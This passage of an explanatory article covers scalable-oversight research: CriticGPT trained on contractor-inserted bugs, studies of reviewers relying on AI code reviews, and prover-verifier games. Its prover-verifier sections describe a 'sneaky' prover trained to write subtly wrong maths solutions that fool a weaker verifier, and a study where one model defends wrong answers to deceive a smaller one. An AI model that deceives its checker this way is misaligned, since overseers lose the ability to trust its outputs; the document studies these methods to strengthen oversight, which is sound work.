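The team didn't strictly enforce the rule that the critic must miss the bug at least once in three tries, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated the critic twice while collecting data, so contractors had to fool ChatGPT for much of the data and an early version of CriticGPT for much of the rest. The paper's figures for total and average length imply about 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones, although it describes the altered ones as the large majority.

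The reward model learned to predict the overall ratings. Its training data included all the comparisons of critiques, plus as many of ChatGPT's ordinary comparisons as the available computing power allowed. The team then trained the critic to score highly on the reward model, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update changes the model. If the training works, a critique that explains the shared list scores higher than one about the function's name, and the critic learns to write more critiques like the first.

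### Why the team inserted bugs

The main advantage of having people insert bugs is that the rater knows some of the bugs in advance. People can insert a bug they understand even if they would never have found it in someone else's code. The rankings can therefore reward critics for catching bugs that the raters would have missed, though not bugs that the raters couldn't understand.

Two raters often disagreed about which critique of ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT code was better. Inserting a bug and showing them its description made them agree significantly more often. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little about finding one. An existing collection of bugs would solve that problem, but its code would look less like ChatGPT's.

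The answer key covers only the inserted bug. If a critic also reports an obscure problem elsewhere in the program, the rater has to judge that claim unaided. Raters agreed less about nitpicks, false alarms and missed problems than about whether a critique had caught the inserted bug.

To test how much the inserted bugs helped, the team trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on inserted bugs and natural errors. McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower agreement between raters on these comparisons made the reward model worse. GPT-4 did the scoring instead of people, and the paper gives no figures for this test. The test also can't separate the benefit of having a known answer from the benefit of practising on code with more serious bugs.

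Inserted bugs would be poor training material if the contractors' edits left obvious traces. The team checked this by training classifiers to tell altered from unaltered code, and the task was difficult for small models. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Critics therefore often stated bugs that the classifier had failed to detect, whereas Saunders and colleagues had worried about models that detect flaws without stating them. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier isn't enough to reveal a model's knowledge.

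### Searching for a longer critique

After PPO, CriticGPT's critiques were more precise than ChatGPT's, but they could be less comprehensive on natural errors. To address this, the team used Force Sampling Beam Search, in which the critic writes many candidate critiques and the reward model helps choose between them.

1. The search program adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to highlight some part of the code. The critic writes four different critiques from this point.
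2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program deletes the last paragraph of each if it contains no highlight, then opens another quotation. The critic must now comment on something else, and it continues each of the two critiques in four ways.
4. The program repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds. This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.

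From all 28, the program chooses the critique with the highest total:

total = reward score + bonus × number of highlights

The bonus favours longer critiques, but the reward score should fall if the extra comments are wrong or trivial. Suppose the search on the list program produces three candidates. Critique A reports only the shared list. Critique B adds two minor remarks, and Critique C adds another minor remark and a false claim that the function fails when n is zero.

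| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total with bonus 0.1 | Total with bonus 0.3 | Total with bonus 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | **2.1** | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| B | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | **2.5** | 3.4 |
| C | 5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | **3.7** |

The program chooses A with the smallest bonus, B with the middle one and C with the largest. The additional comments don't help a rater in this example, but in code with several bugs, a larger bonus might favour a critique that catches another bug.

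The team tried four bonuses, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlights, and normally used the one that gave four. With the same search and reward model, ChatGPT also wrote more comprehensive critiques, but it didn't reach high precision. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between comprehensiveness and precision is best for RLHF, because it was too expensive to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting.

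The search also relies heavily on the reward model. When the critic reviews new code, there is no contractor's comment to show where the bugs are, so the search can select a false alarm that the reward model scores highly.

### How far the training carries over to natural errors

A larger model would also catch more bugs, and the team estimated how much larger it would need to be to match the effect of their training. They compared critics pre-trained with between one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the full amount. Pre-training is the initial and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Extending the trend for ChatGPT suggested that it would need around 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT didn't use the search. The team calls this a naive extrapolation, since it goes well beyond the largest model they tested. The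 estimate also applies only to inserted bugs, which CriticGPT had practised on.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs are quite different from natural errors. For comparison, they collected ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. CriticGPT without the search did relatively better on inserted bugs. It had also learned to leave out of its critiques many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

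The training still carried over to natural errors to some extent. CriticGPT had better recall and precision on them than a version of ChatGPT with a more comparable amount of training. But a person had already found every error in this test, so the test doesn't measure how well CriticGPT catches natural errors that people overlook, which matter most for scalable oversight.

The code was also short. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the work focused on errors that can be pointed out in one place, whereas real mistakes can be spread across an answer. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85 on synthetic samples but only 0.07 on real code changes. The real changes were about 20 times larger, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the type of bug made a difference.

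OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They write that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. They also found that training a reviewer specifically for code review improved it even when it could already search the whole codebase and run code.

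### Critics trained on machine-made errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, hoping these would be closer to the mistakes models make by accident. Several later projects have used machine-made errors, though many of them train models to repair bugs rather than write critiques.

Asking a model for bugs seems to produce a narrow range. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared bugs that an AI agent was told to insert into software projects with bugs it introduced by accident while adding features. Most of the deliberate bugs involved faulty bookkeeping or data that the program shared or changed by mistake, as in the list of n lists. The accidental bugs were more varied and closer to those in real projects. They were also harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones. *BuggyMLE* (2026) also found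 that models had the most trouble repairing the inserted bugs rated most realistic.

A wider range of errors may not be enough, however. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted arithmetic mistakes into worked multiplications and trained small models to notice and correct them. Their error generator could exactly reproduce 99 of the 100 natural mistakes they checked from one model, gemma-3. After training, that model recognised 83% of inserted mistakes but only 20% of natural ones. Wu and colleagues think this is because of the context, since a model makes its natural mistakes at points where it is prone to them. The models were tiny by current standards and were checking their own work, so a stronger, separate critic might do better.

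Training the critic against an opponent has given more encouraging results. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to turn correct steps in maths solutions into wrong ones and another, the critic, to detect the errors. A wrong step counted only if a third model, which had solved the problem at least 75% of the time from the original step, failed every time from the altered one. The critic gained a point for detecting the error and lost one for missing it, and the opponent scored the reverse. Kirchner and colleagues had earlier used a similar contest to train their verifier.

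On ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the errors, the critic's average score rose from 71% to 78%, so training on deliberate errors also helped with natural ones. On DeltaBench, which contains longer solutions, the average rose from 55% to 61%, but only because the critic accepted more of the correct steps. The share of wrong steps that it caught fell from 64% to 53%. Both models had been trained on natural errors labelled by people before the contest began, so the result doesn't show that invented errors alone would be enough.

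Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, show why real examples may be necessary. They trained a single model to insert and repair bugs, rewarding it for bugs that were difficult but possible to fix. Automatic tests could confirm that a bug broke the program, but not that it was realistic. The model drifted towards strange bugs and lost some of its early progress on realistic ones.

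The team then rewarded bugs that resembled a reference set of 900 examples, and included those examples in the repair training. The average repair rate rose from 29% to 36%. The largest gains were on errors that other models had made while trying to write correct code. On errors from the weaker of these models, the repair rate rose from 9% to 21%. A smaller reference set of 50 bugs also helped.

Other methods start from real errors. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a model that learns to insert bugs by training on real bug fixes in reverse. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes reusing a model's failed repairs as new bugs. Machine-made errors seem to resemble natural ones more closely when they are based on real examples. But someone has to find those examples first, so this approach helps less with types of error that people have never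 recognised.

Shao and colleagues trained their proof verifier on a model's own mistakes rather than inserted errors. The model wrote proofs for problems from a pool of about 17,500, and experts scored a sample of them. In the last two rounds of training, automatic checks replaced the experts. The verifier examined each proof several times, and further checks decided by majority vote whether the flaws it reported were real. If no flaw was confirmed, the proof was labeled correct. The team found that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. But a flaw that the verifier missed every time would enter the training data in a proof labeled correct, whereas a contractor who inserts a bug knows it is there.

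## What CriticGPT changed for human code reviewers

CriticGPT could catch many bugs and still help raters little if they ignored its correct comments or believed its false ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors write critiques of ChatGPT's code with and without CriticGPT's help. Other contractors then compared these critiques with each other and with critiques written by models alone.

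### How the contractors worked

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about fifty minutes to review an answer, and they could run the code and consult reference manuals. They declined 4% of the tasks, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

Contractors working without CriticGPT wrote a critique from scratch. Those working with it started from a form that already contained its critique, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added new ones.

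One of the paper's sample critiques shows the choices a contractor would face. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path starts with those characters. CriticGPT's first comment correctly identifies that a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass. Its second comment is that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstates the severity of the problems it lists after the first. A good reviewer would keep the first comment and delete or tone down the second.

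For the evaluation, contractors rated four critiques of the same code at a time, without knowing who or what had written them, and never rated their own. They also saw a description of a known bug in the code. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on the same questions that contractors had answered for the training data. A critique counted as comprehensive if it pointed out every clear and severe problem.

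The team compared CriticGPT with people on both inserted bugs and natural errors. CriticGPT had an advantage on the inserted bugs because it had been trained on similar ones, while the natural errors favoured people because an earlier human rater had caught each of them.

### People, critics and teams

ChatGPT and CriticGPT each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people working alone, and CriticGPT caught the most. McAleese and colleagues chart these rates but don't give exact figures. Raters preferred the models' critiques of the code with inserted bugs to human critiques more than 80% of the time.

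The researchers read the human critiques to find out why people did so badly. It was mainly because people made fewer comments when they worked alone, despite spending fifty minutes on a task. They also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, such as how a particular Python library worked, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. So the result mostly supports the modest claim that AI makes raters more thorough. The cases where people lacked knowledge are more relevant to the stronger claim that AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge well by themselves, but the team didn't report separate results for those cases.

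With CriticGPT's help, people wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than they did alone, on both test sets, but these critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. People did help reduce false alarms. ChatGPT's critiques contained false alarms and nitpicks most often, followed by CriticGPT's, then those of people working with CriticGPT, and finally those of people working alone. This fits the fact that contractors deleted comments from the pre-filled critiques more often than they added them.

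On natural errors, the teams' critiques also had fewer false alarms and nitpicks than equally comprehensive critiques from a model alone.

The comparison between people and AI critics is a little unfair to the critics, because raters recorded whether a critique contained at least one false alarm. If each comment had a 5% chance of being a false alarm, a critique with four comments would have a 19% chance of containing at least one. The critics wrote longer critiques than people did, so length may explain part of the gap.

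Raters' overall preferences on natural errors show how close the teams and the critic were:

| Critiques compared | Raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone and a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT and a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT alone and ChatGPT alone | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error in each direction, so all three results are clearly above the 50% that equally good critiques would get. We can compare the team with CriticGPT on the Elo scale, the chess ranking system that the researchers also used for their critics. It works like a reward model's scores but with larger numbers, so a 400-point lead means raters prefer one critique to the other by 10 to 1. CriticGPT is about 91 points ahead of a person alone, and the team is about 73 points ahead. The 18-point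 difference implies that raters would prefer CriticGPT's critique to the team's about 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie given these margins of error.

The paper's abstract and OpenAI's announcement both report a 63% preference rate, but for different comparisons. In the abstract, McAleese and colleagues write that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. In the announcement, OpenAI gives 63% as the rate at which raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. The table shows that both statements are correct, because the two comparisons gave almost the same number. OpenAI also reports that raters preferred critiques from people using CriticGPT to critiques from people without it "more than 60%" of the time, which is the 60.4% in the table. All of these figures measure preferences between critiques, not the share of bugs caught.

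### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues looked for errors that raters had missed by running CriticGPT, without its search procedure, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers weren't code, so they were unlike anything CriticGPT had been trained on.

Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

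The 24% covers only the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so it doesn't show that reading a critique made raters four times as likely to notice a flaw. Selection alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 answers have a flaw that any second rater would notice, and that CriticGPT reports a problem in 250 answers, including all 60. Raters who review those 250 will mark down 24% of them, even if they never look at the critiques. To measure the effect of the critiques, the team would have needed some raters to review the same answers without them.

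Even then, the critic would be useful for choosing which answers to check again. The reward model also helped with this. When the researchers prioritised answers whose critiques it had scored highly, contractors were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer false alarms. But there was no answer key, so in some of the 24%, a persuasive false alarm may have led a contractor to mark down a good answer. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes make such mistakes.

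### From more bugs to a better model

A longer list of bugs matters for RLHF only if it leads raters to choose better answers. McAleese and colleagues report a direct test of this in an appendix. They used hard competition-style programming problems, where automatic tests can establish whether a solution works. ChatGPT rarely solved them, so the team sampled many attempts to get pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution without running any code, and some of them also saw one critique of each solution.

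The critiques produced a small improvement that wasn't statistically significant. People became less accurate as the problems got harder, so there was plenty of room for help, but the critics couldn't spot the bugs in the failed solutions. The researchers suspect this was because they had used far more computing power to find a working solution than to write the critiques. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, and a better one might have helped more. Still, this is the paper's most direct test of whether critics help people pick correct answers, and the result was broadly negative.

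The team also didn't test whether assisted ratings produce a better model. Their ideal experiment would train one coding model on ratings from assisted contractors and another on ratings from unassisted contractors, then compare the code the two models write. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better model.

Helping raters catch more bugs might not improve RLHF. The CriticGPT paper notes that a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the ratings can make RLHF worse. Suppose, for example, that a critic often flags missing error handling unnecessarily, and raters mark down short, clear programs as a result. Unassisted raters would have their own unreasonable complaints, but raters who all use the same critic would make the same mistakes, and a reward model learns mistakes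 that raters share. A critic could therefore help each rater catch more bugs while making the remaining errors more damaging.

OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into its rating process. McAleese and colleagues note that few long-term studies of such systems in use track both the contractors' productivity and the quality of the final model.

### Reviewers who start from a machine's review

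The contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique added few comments of their own. Independent research suggests that people often do this when given a pre-written review, and that it can cancel out the review's benefit.

The closest comparison is an experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted problems in programs of 75 to 528 lines and asked 29 experienced developers to review them. Most of the problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave incorrectly. The developers reviewed some programs without help. For others, they started from either a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, or a review listing every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatically generated.

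| Results per review | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Time taken, mean | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT reported, so their reviews became longer. But they found no more of the planted problems, and two outside developers judged the additional problems from ChatGPT to be less severe than the planted ones. ChatGPT missed a bug in one program that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the AI saved time, even when its review was complete.

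ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added little to them. If the developers had searched as well as they did without help, and independently of ChatGPT, the combined reviews would have contained about 71%. That estimate is too high if people and ChatGPT tend to miss the same problems, but some of the shortfall probably arose because developers who started from a machine's review mostly commented on the lines it had already mentioned. Developers without help commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review.

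Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment, with 24 reviews in each condition, may have been too small. They estimate that ChatGPT's review made no difference to the odds of finding a planted problem, but the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them. Even so, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on bug detection, cites a controlled study with the same findings as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

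These findings can be reconciled with the CriticGPT results. In both experiments, reviewers who started from an AI review found roughly what the AI had found. This was a large improvement for OpenAI's contractors, because CriticGPT caught many more bugs than they did, but it didn't help the developers, who were already about as good as ChatGPT. Current models are much better at finding bugs than GPT-4 was, so repeating the experiment with developers might well show a benefit. But a better critic wouldn't necessarily help people find bugs that it misses.

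People also react this way to comments from other people. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli studied how 85 developers reviewed code when they could see earlier reviewers' comments. About 70% of the participants were prone to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily. But the comments could also help reviewers find specific types of bugs that they would otherwise have overlooked.

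If the critic finds the bugs, the person's main contribution is to reject the critic's mistakes, which probably gets harder as the code gets more complex. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code change. They accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was complex. Labeling the change as written by an AI rather than a person made no detectable difference, so telling reviewers that a suggestion came from an AI may not make them more careful.

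Checking suggestions also takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which an AI system proposed code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw these proposals spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's work too. The slowdown disappeared in a second trial, which showed the proposals to the code's author but collapsed them for the reviewer.

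Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the AI's. This saves no time, but it should preserve what the person and the AI each find independently, which may be a lot. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT to review 179 sets of changes that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions, so someone who only checked its list would miss most of what people found. It also reported many problems that the human reviewers hadn't, and about 40% of these were meaningful.

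But developers may not like this order. When the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two versions of an AI review tool, its developers generally preferred the one that gave them a review at the start to the one that waited for their questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, according to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025). In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They had found helpful ways to deal with the other serious problems they reported, including inaccurate comments, but not with this one.

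## How prover-verifier training makes a solution checkable

A critic gives the rater a second text to read alongside the answer. Kirchner and colleagues instead trained the model that writes the answer to make its solutions easier to check. They had a strong model solve school maths problems and rewarded it for solutions that a much weaker model could judge correctly, hoping that people would find these solutions easier to judge too. They used the weaker model in place of people because it can score any number of solutions, and because they could vary how much weaker it was than the strong one.

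They adapted the method from a game that Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*.

### The original game

Two neural networks play the game. The verifier has limited abilities, and its training rewards it for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover is more powerful and sends the verifier one message. Its training rewards it whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. When "yes" is correct, the same answer earns both networks a reward, but when "no" is correct, the prover is rewarded for misleading the verifier. The verifier therefore benefits from the messages only if it learns to check them.

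In one test, each image was a grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue while looking at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier learned to look there and reject the lookalikes. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, but the prover couldn't fool it. A verifier trained with a prover that was always honest accepted every false claim in the same test.

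Anil and colleagues proved that the game works as intended when the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does and before it sees the question. It then has to choose a checking rule that will hold up against the most deceptive prover. Other arrangements can fail. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, since anything informative would help the verifier say "no". If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages, because neither gains by changing alone. If the verifier knows the question before it chooses, it can settle on the right answer to that question without learning to check anything.

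### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues changed the task from answering yes-or-no questions to judging worked solutions. The verifier reads a problem x and a solution z and gives a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution is to be correct. In its helpful role, the prover should write a correct solution h(x), and in its sneaky role, it should write a wrong solution s(x) that looks correct.

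Let c(x, z) be 1 if the solution's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A prover is checkable by a given verifier if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1. The helpful prover always solves the problem, and the verifier always accepts its solution.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover p of the same type, if c(x, p(x)) = 0, then v(x, p(x)) = 0. The verifier rejects every wrong solution that such a prover can write, including those written to fool it.

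Only the final answer counts towards c, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is still "correct". A verifier that meets both conditions tells right answers from wrong ones, but it may accept an argument that a mathematician would reject.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness mixes up solving problems with writing checkable solutions. A model might fail some problems and still write easily checked solutions to the ones it solves. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions. This lets them split the work between a solver, which they train only for accuracy, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer.

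### The objectives and the theorem

The verifier's objective is to make its scores match the truth for both roles:

R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

Here E is the average over problems, and l is a penalty that is zero only if the score equals the correct verdict. The prover's objective is:

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

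The second input to the reward r is 1 if the solution fits the role, meaning it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. The reward must be higher for any solution that fits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the verifier's score.

Theorem 1 states that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they form part of a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier moves first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy, the other responds as well as it can, and neither could gain by changing.

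To prove this, suppose the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover would get a higher reward by switching to that solution, and the verifier would then be penalized. A verifier that judges everything correctly is never penalized, so the verifier can't score a wrong solution above zero at equilibrium. The helpful prover can't give a wrong answer at equilibrium either, because it would get a higher reward for a correct one.

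The theorem assumes that the prover can be any rule that assigns one solution to each problem, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. Language models don't satisfy the first assumption, because their output is partly random and a model of a given size can represent only some of the possible rules. Training also isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues therefore aimed for an approximation, with a prover that is usually correct and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

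The proof also relies on a verifier that never makes a mistake. Kim and Lee say this in their version, where the verifier that reaches zero penalty is "a perfect classifier". So the theorem describes what success would look like but doesn't show that a small model can be such a verifier.

### One round of training

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had already been trained a little on maths solutions written by people. The team combined a collection of grade-school maths problems with 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT, and used half to train the verifier and the other half to train the prover. Each round had the following steps.

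1. The team collects correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers. In the first round, these come from the initial prover and contain only its natural errors.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It learns from pairs, much as a reward model learns from raters' choices, but known answers replace the raters.
3. The prover receives new problems, each with a randomly chosen role. In the sneaky role, its instructions ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one, the verifier scores the solution, and reinforcement learning makes high-reward solutions more likely.
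4. The team adds solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data. The next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

Only the mixture of solutions changes between rounds. Each verifier gets the same number of examples per problem, so if a later one is harder to fool, the new deceptive solutions are the likely reason.

OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, illustrates the process with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A helpful solution shows that Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9 and her father is 5 × 9 = 45.

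A sneaky solution from round 1 also has Shawna's age as 9, but then contains the error 5 × 9 = 36, which anyone who checks the multiplication will notice. A sneaky solution from round 3 has Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so checking the arithmetic is no longer enough. The reader has to return to the problem and notice that the 5 in 3 × 5 should have been Aliya's age.

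The flaws also became more localised over the rounds. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions, the worst portion of each still scored very low, but the average portion scored higher in later rounds. One late solution calculates how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps follow correctly from that mistake.

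### Three ways to reward the prover

The team tried three reward rules, which differ in how they weigh the verifier's score against the assigned role.

- **Signed relative convincingness** puts convincingness first. The verifier's score is compared with the average for several solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. Above the average, a solution earns its lead over the average if it fits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't.
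- **Correctness-gated convincingness** puts the role first. A solution that fits the role earns the verifier's score, and any other solution gets −2.
- **Iterative goodharting** has no roles. Every solution earns the verifier's score, as in ordinary RLHF with a reward model.

Suppose the prover, in the sneaky role, writes three solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, and the verifier scores them 1.1, 0.8 and −0.4, for an average of 0.5. (In practice, scores aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1.)

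| Final answer | Verifier's score | Convincingness first | Role first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, correct | 1.1 | −0.6 | **−2** | 1.1 |
| 75, wrong but plausible | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 36, wrong and clumsy | −0.4 | **−1** | −0.4 | **−0.4** |

The lowest reward under each rule is in bold. When the rule puts the role first, a sneaky prover gets the lowest reward for a correct answer, so it can improve quickly by making crude mistakes. When the rule puts convincingness first, a crude mistake earns less than a correct answer, so the prover has to keep its solutions plausible while it learns to get them wrong.

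The rule that put convincingness first worked best in training. When the rule put the prover's role first, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing, and later verifiers weren't consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so a verifier could do well by recognising the sneaky style without learning anything about maths.

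They tested this idea by training a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. With the role first, the model could do this easily throughout training. With convincingness first, its accuracy fell from almost perfect at the end of the first round to about chance in the last.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team adjusted the mixture of old and new solutions to suit the rule that worked best and reused that mixture for the rule that put the role first. Theorem 1 also doesn't cover the rule that worked best, because that rule breaks one of the theorem's conditions. In the table, the clumsy wrong answer fits the sneaky role but earns less than the correct answer, which doesn't fit the role.

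### Harder to fool, but only at some sizes

Within each round, both roles became more convincing to the verifier. In the early rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. But it needed more training steps to do this in each later round. Kim and Lee saw the same change between the first and second rounds of their version, which used much smaller open models.

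The two roles share one network, so the sneaky role might have slowed down because training pulled the network towards being helpful. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack the verifiers, using each of the three reward rules. These attacks also took longer against later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pre-training compute, after the first round no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of that compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

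Later verifiers were also better at choosing between solutions. When each verifier scored a set of solutions from its own round's helpful prover, half of them correct, the highest-scored solution was right more often in later rounds.

These results show that the verifier became harder to fool, which is weaker than soundness. Soundness covers every prover of the same type, whereas a failed attack shows only that one method didn't succeed in the time allowed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has the same limitation. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to hard science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its opponent was smaller. The paper notes that these rates apply to two particular strategies and don't show how well the best possible deceiver would do.

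The verifier's size also mattered. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover got worse at maths. In one of its solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover wrote for several lines that it would define "useful concepts", then started counting dollars and concluded that he paid $385.

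Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

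If the useful range is relative to the prover, a prover with a hundred times more compute would need a larger verifier. The people reading its solutions would be no more capable than before, so the larger verifier might accept solutions they can't follow.

### The need for known answers

The method depends on known answers at every stage. Without them, the team couldn't label solutions for the verifier or tell whether a prover had played its assigned role. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that the method "still requires ground truth labels". Kim and Lee's version also needs them, and gives the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid producing it.

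Solutions to school maths problems are easy to label as correct or incorrect, since a program can compare the final answer with the answer key. In a task without an answer key, people might supply the labels instead, but the verifier would then learn their shared mistakes, as a reward model does. The sneaky prover wouldn't expose these mistakes, because its reward would depend on the same labels.

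Prover-verifier training needs the correct answer to the whole problem. CriticGPT's training needed only a known bug, which a contractor could insert into any program. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on many subjects that have known answers and hoping that the clarity carries over to subjects that don't. They couldn't test this because they trained on only one dataset. They also suggest replacing some labels with other signals, such as whether a model repeatedly reaches the same answer, but a model can repeat the same mistake.

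### What such games can support in theory

A better protocol might let a weak verifier check harder problems. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares several protocols using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve or check them.

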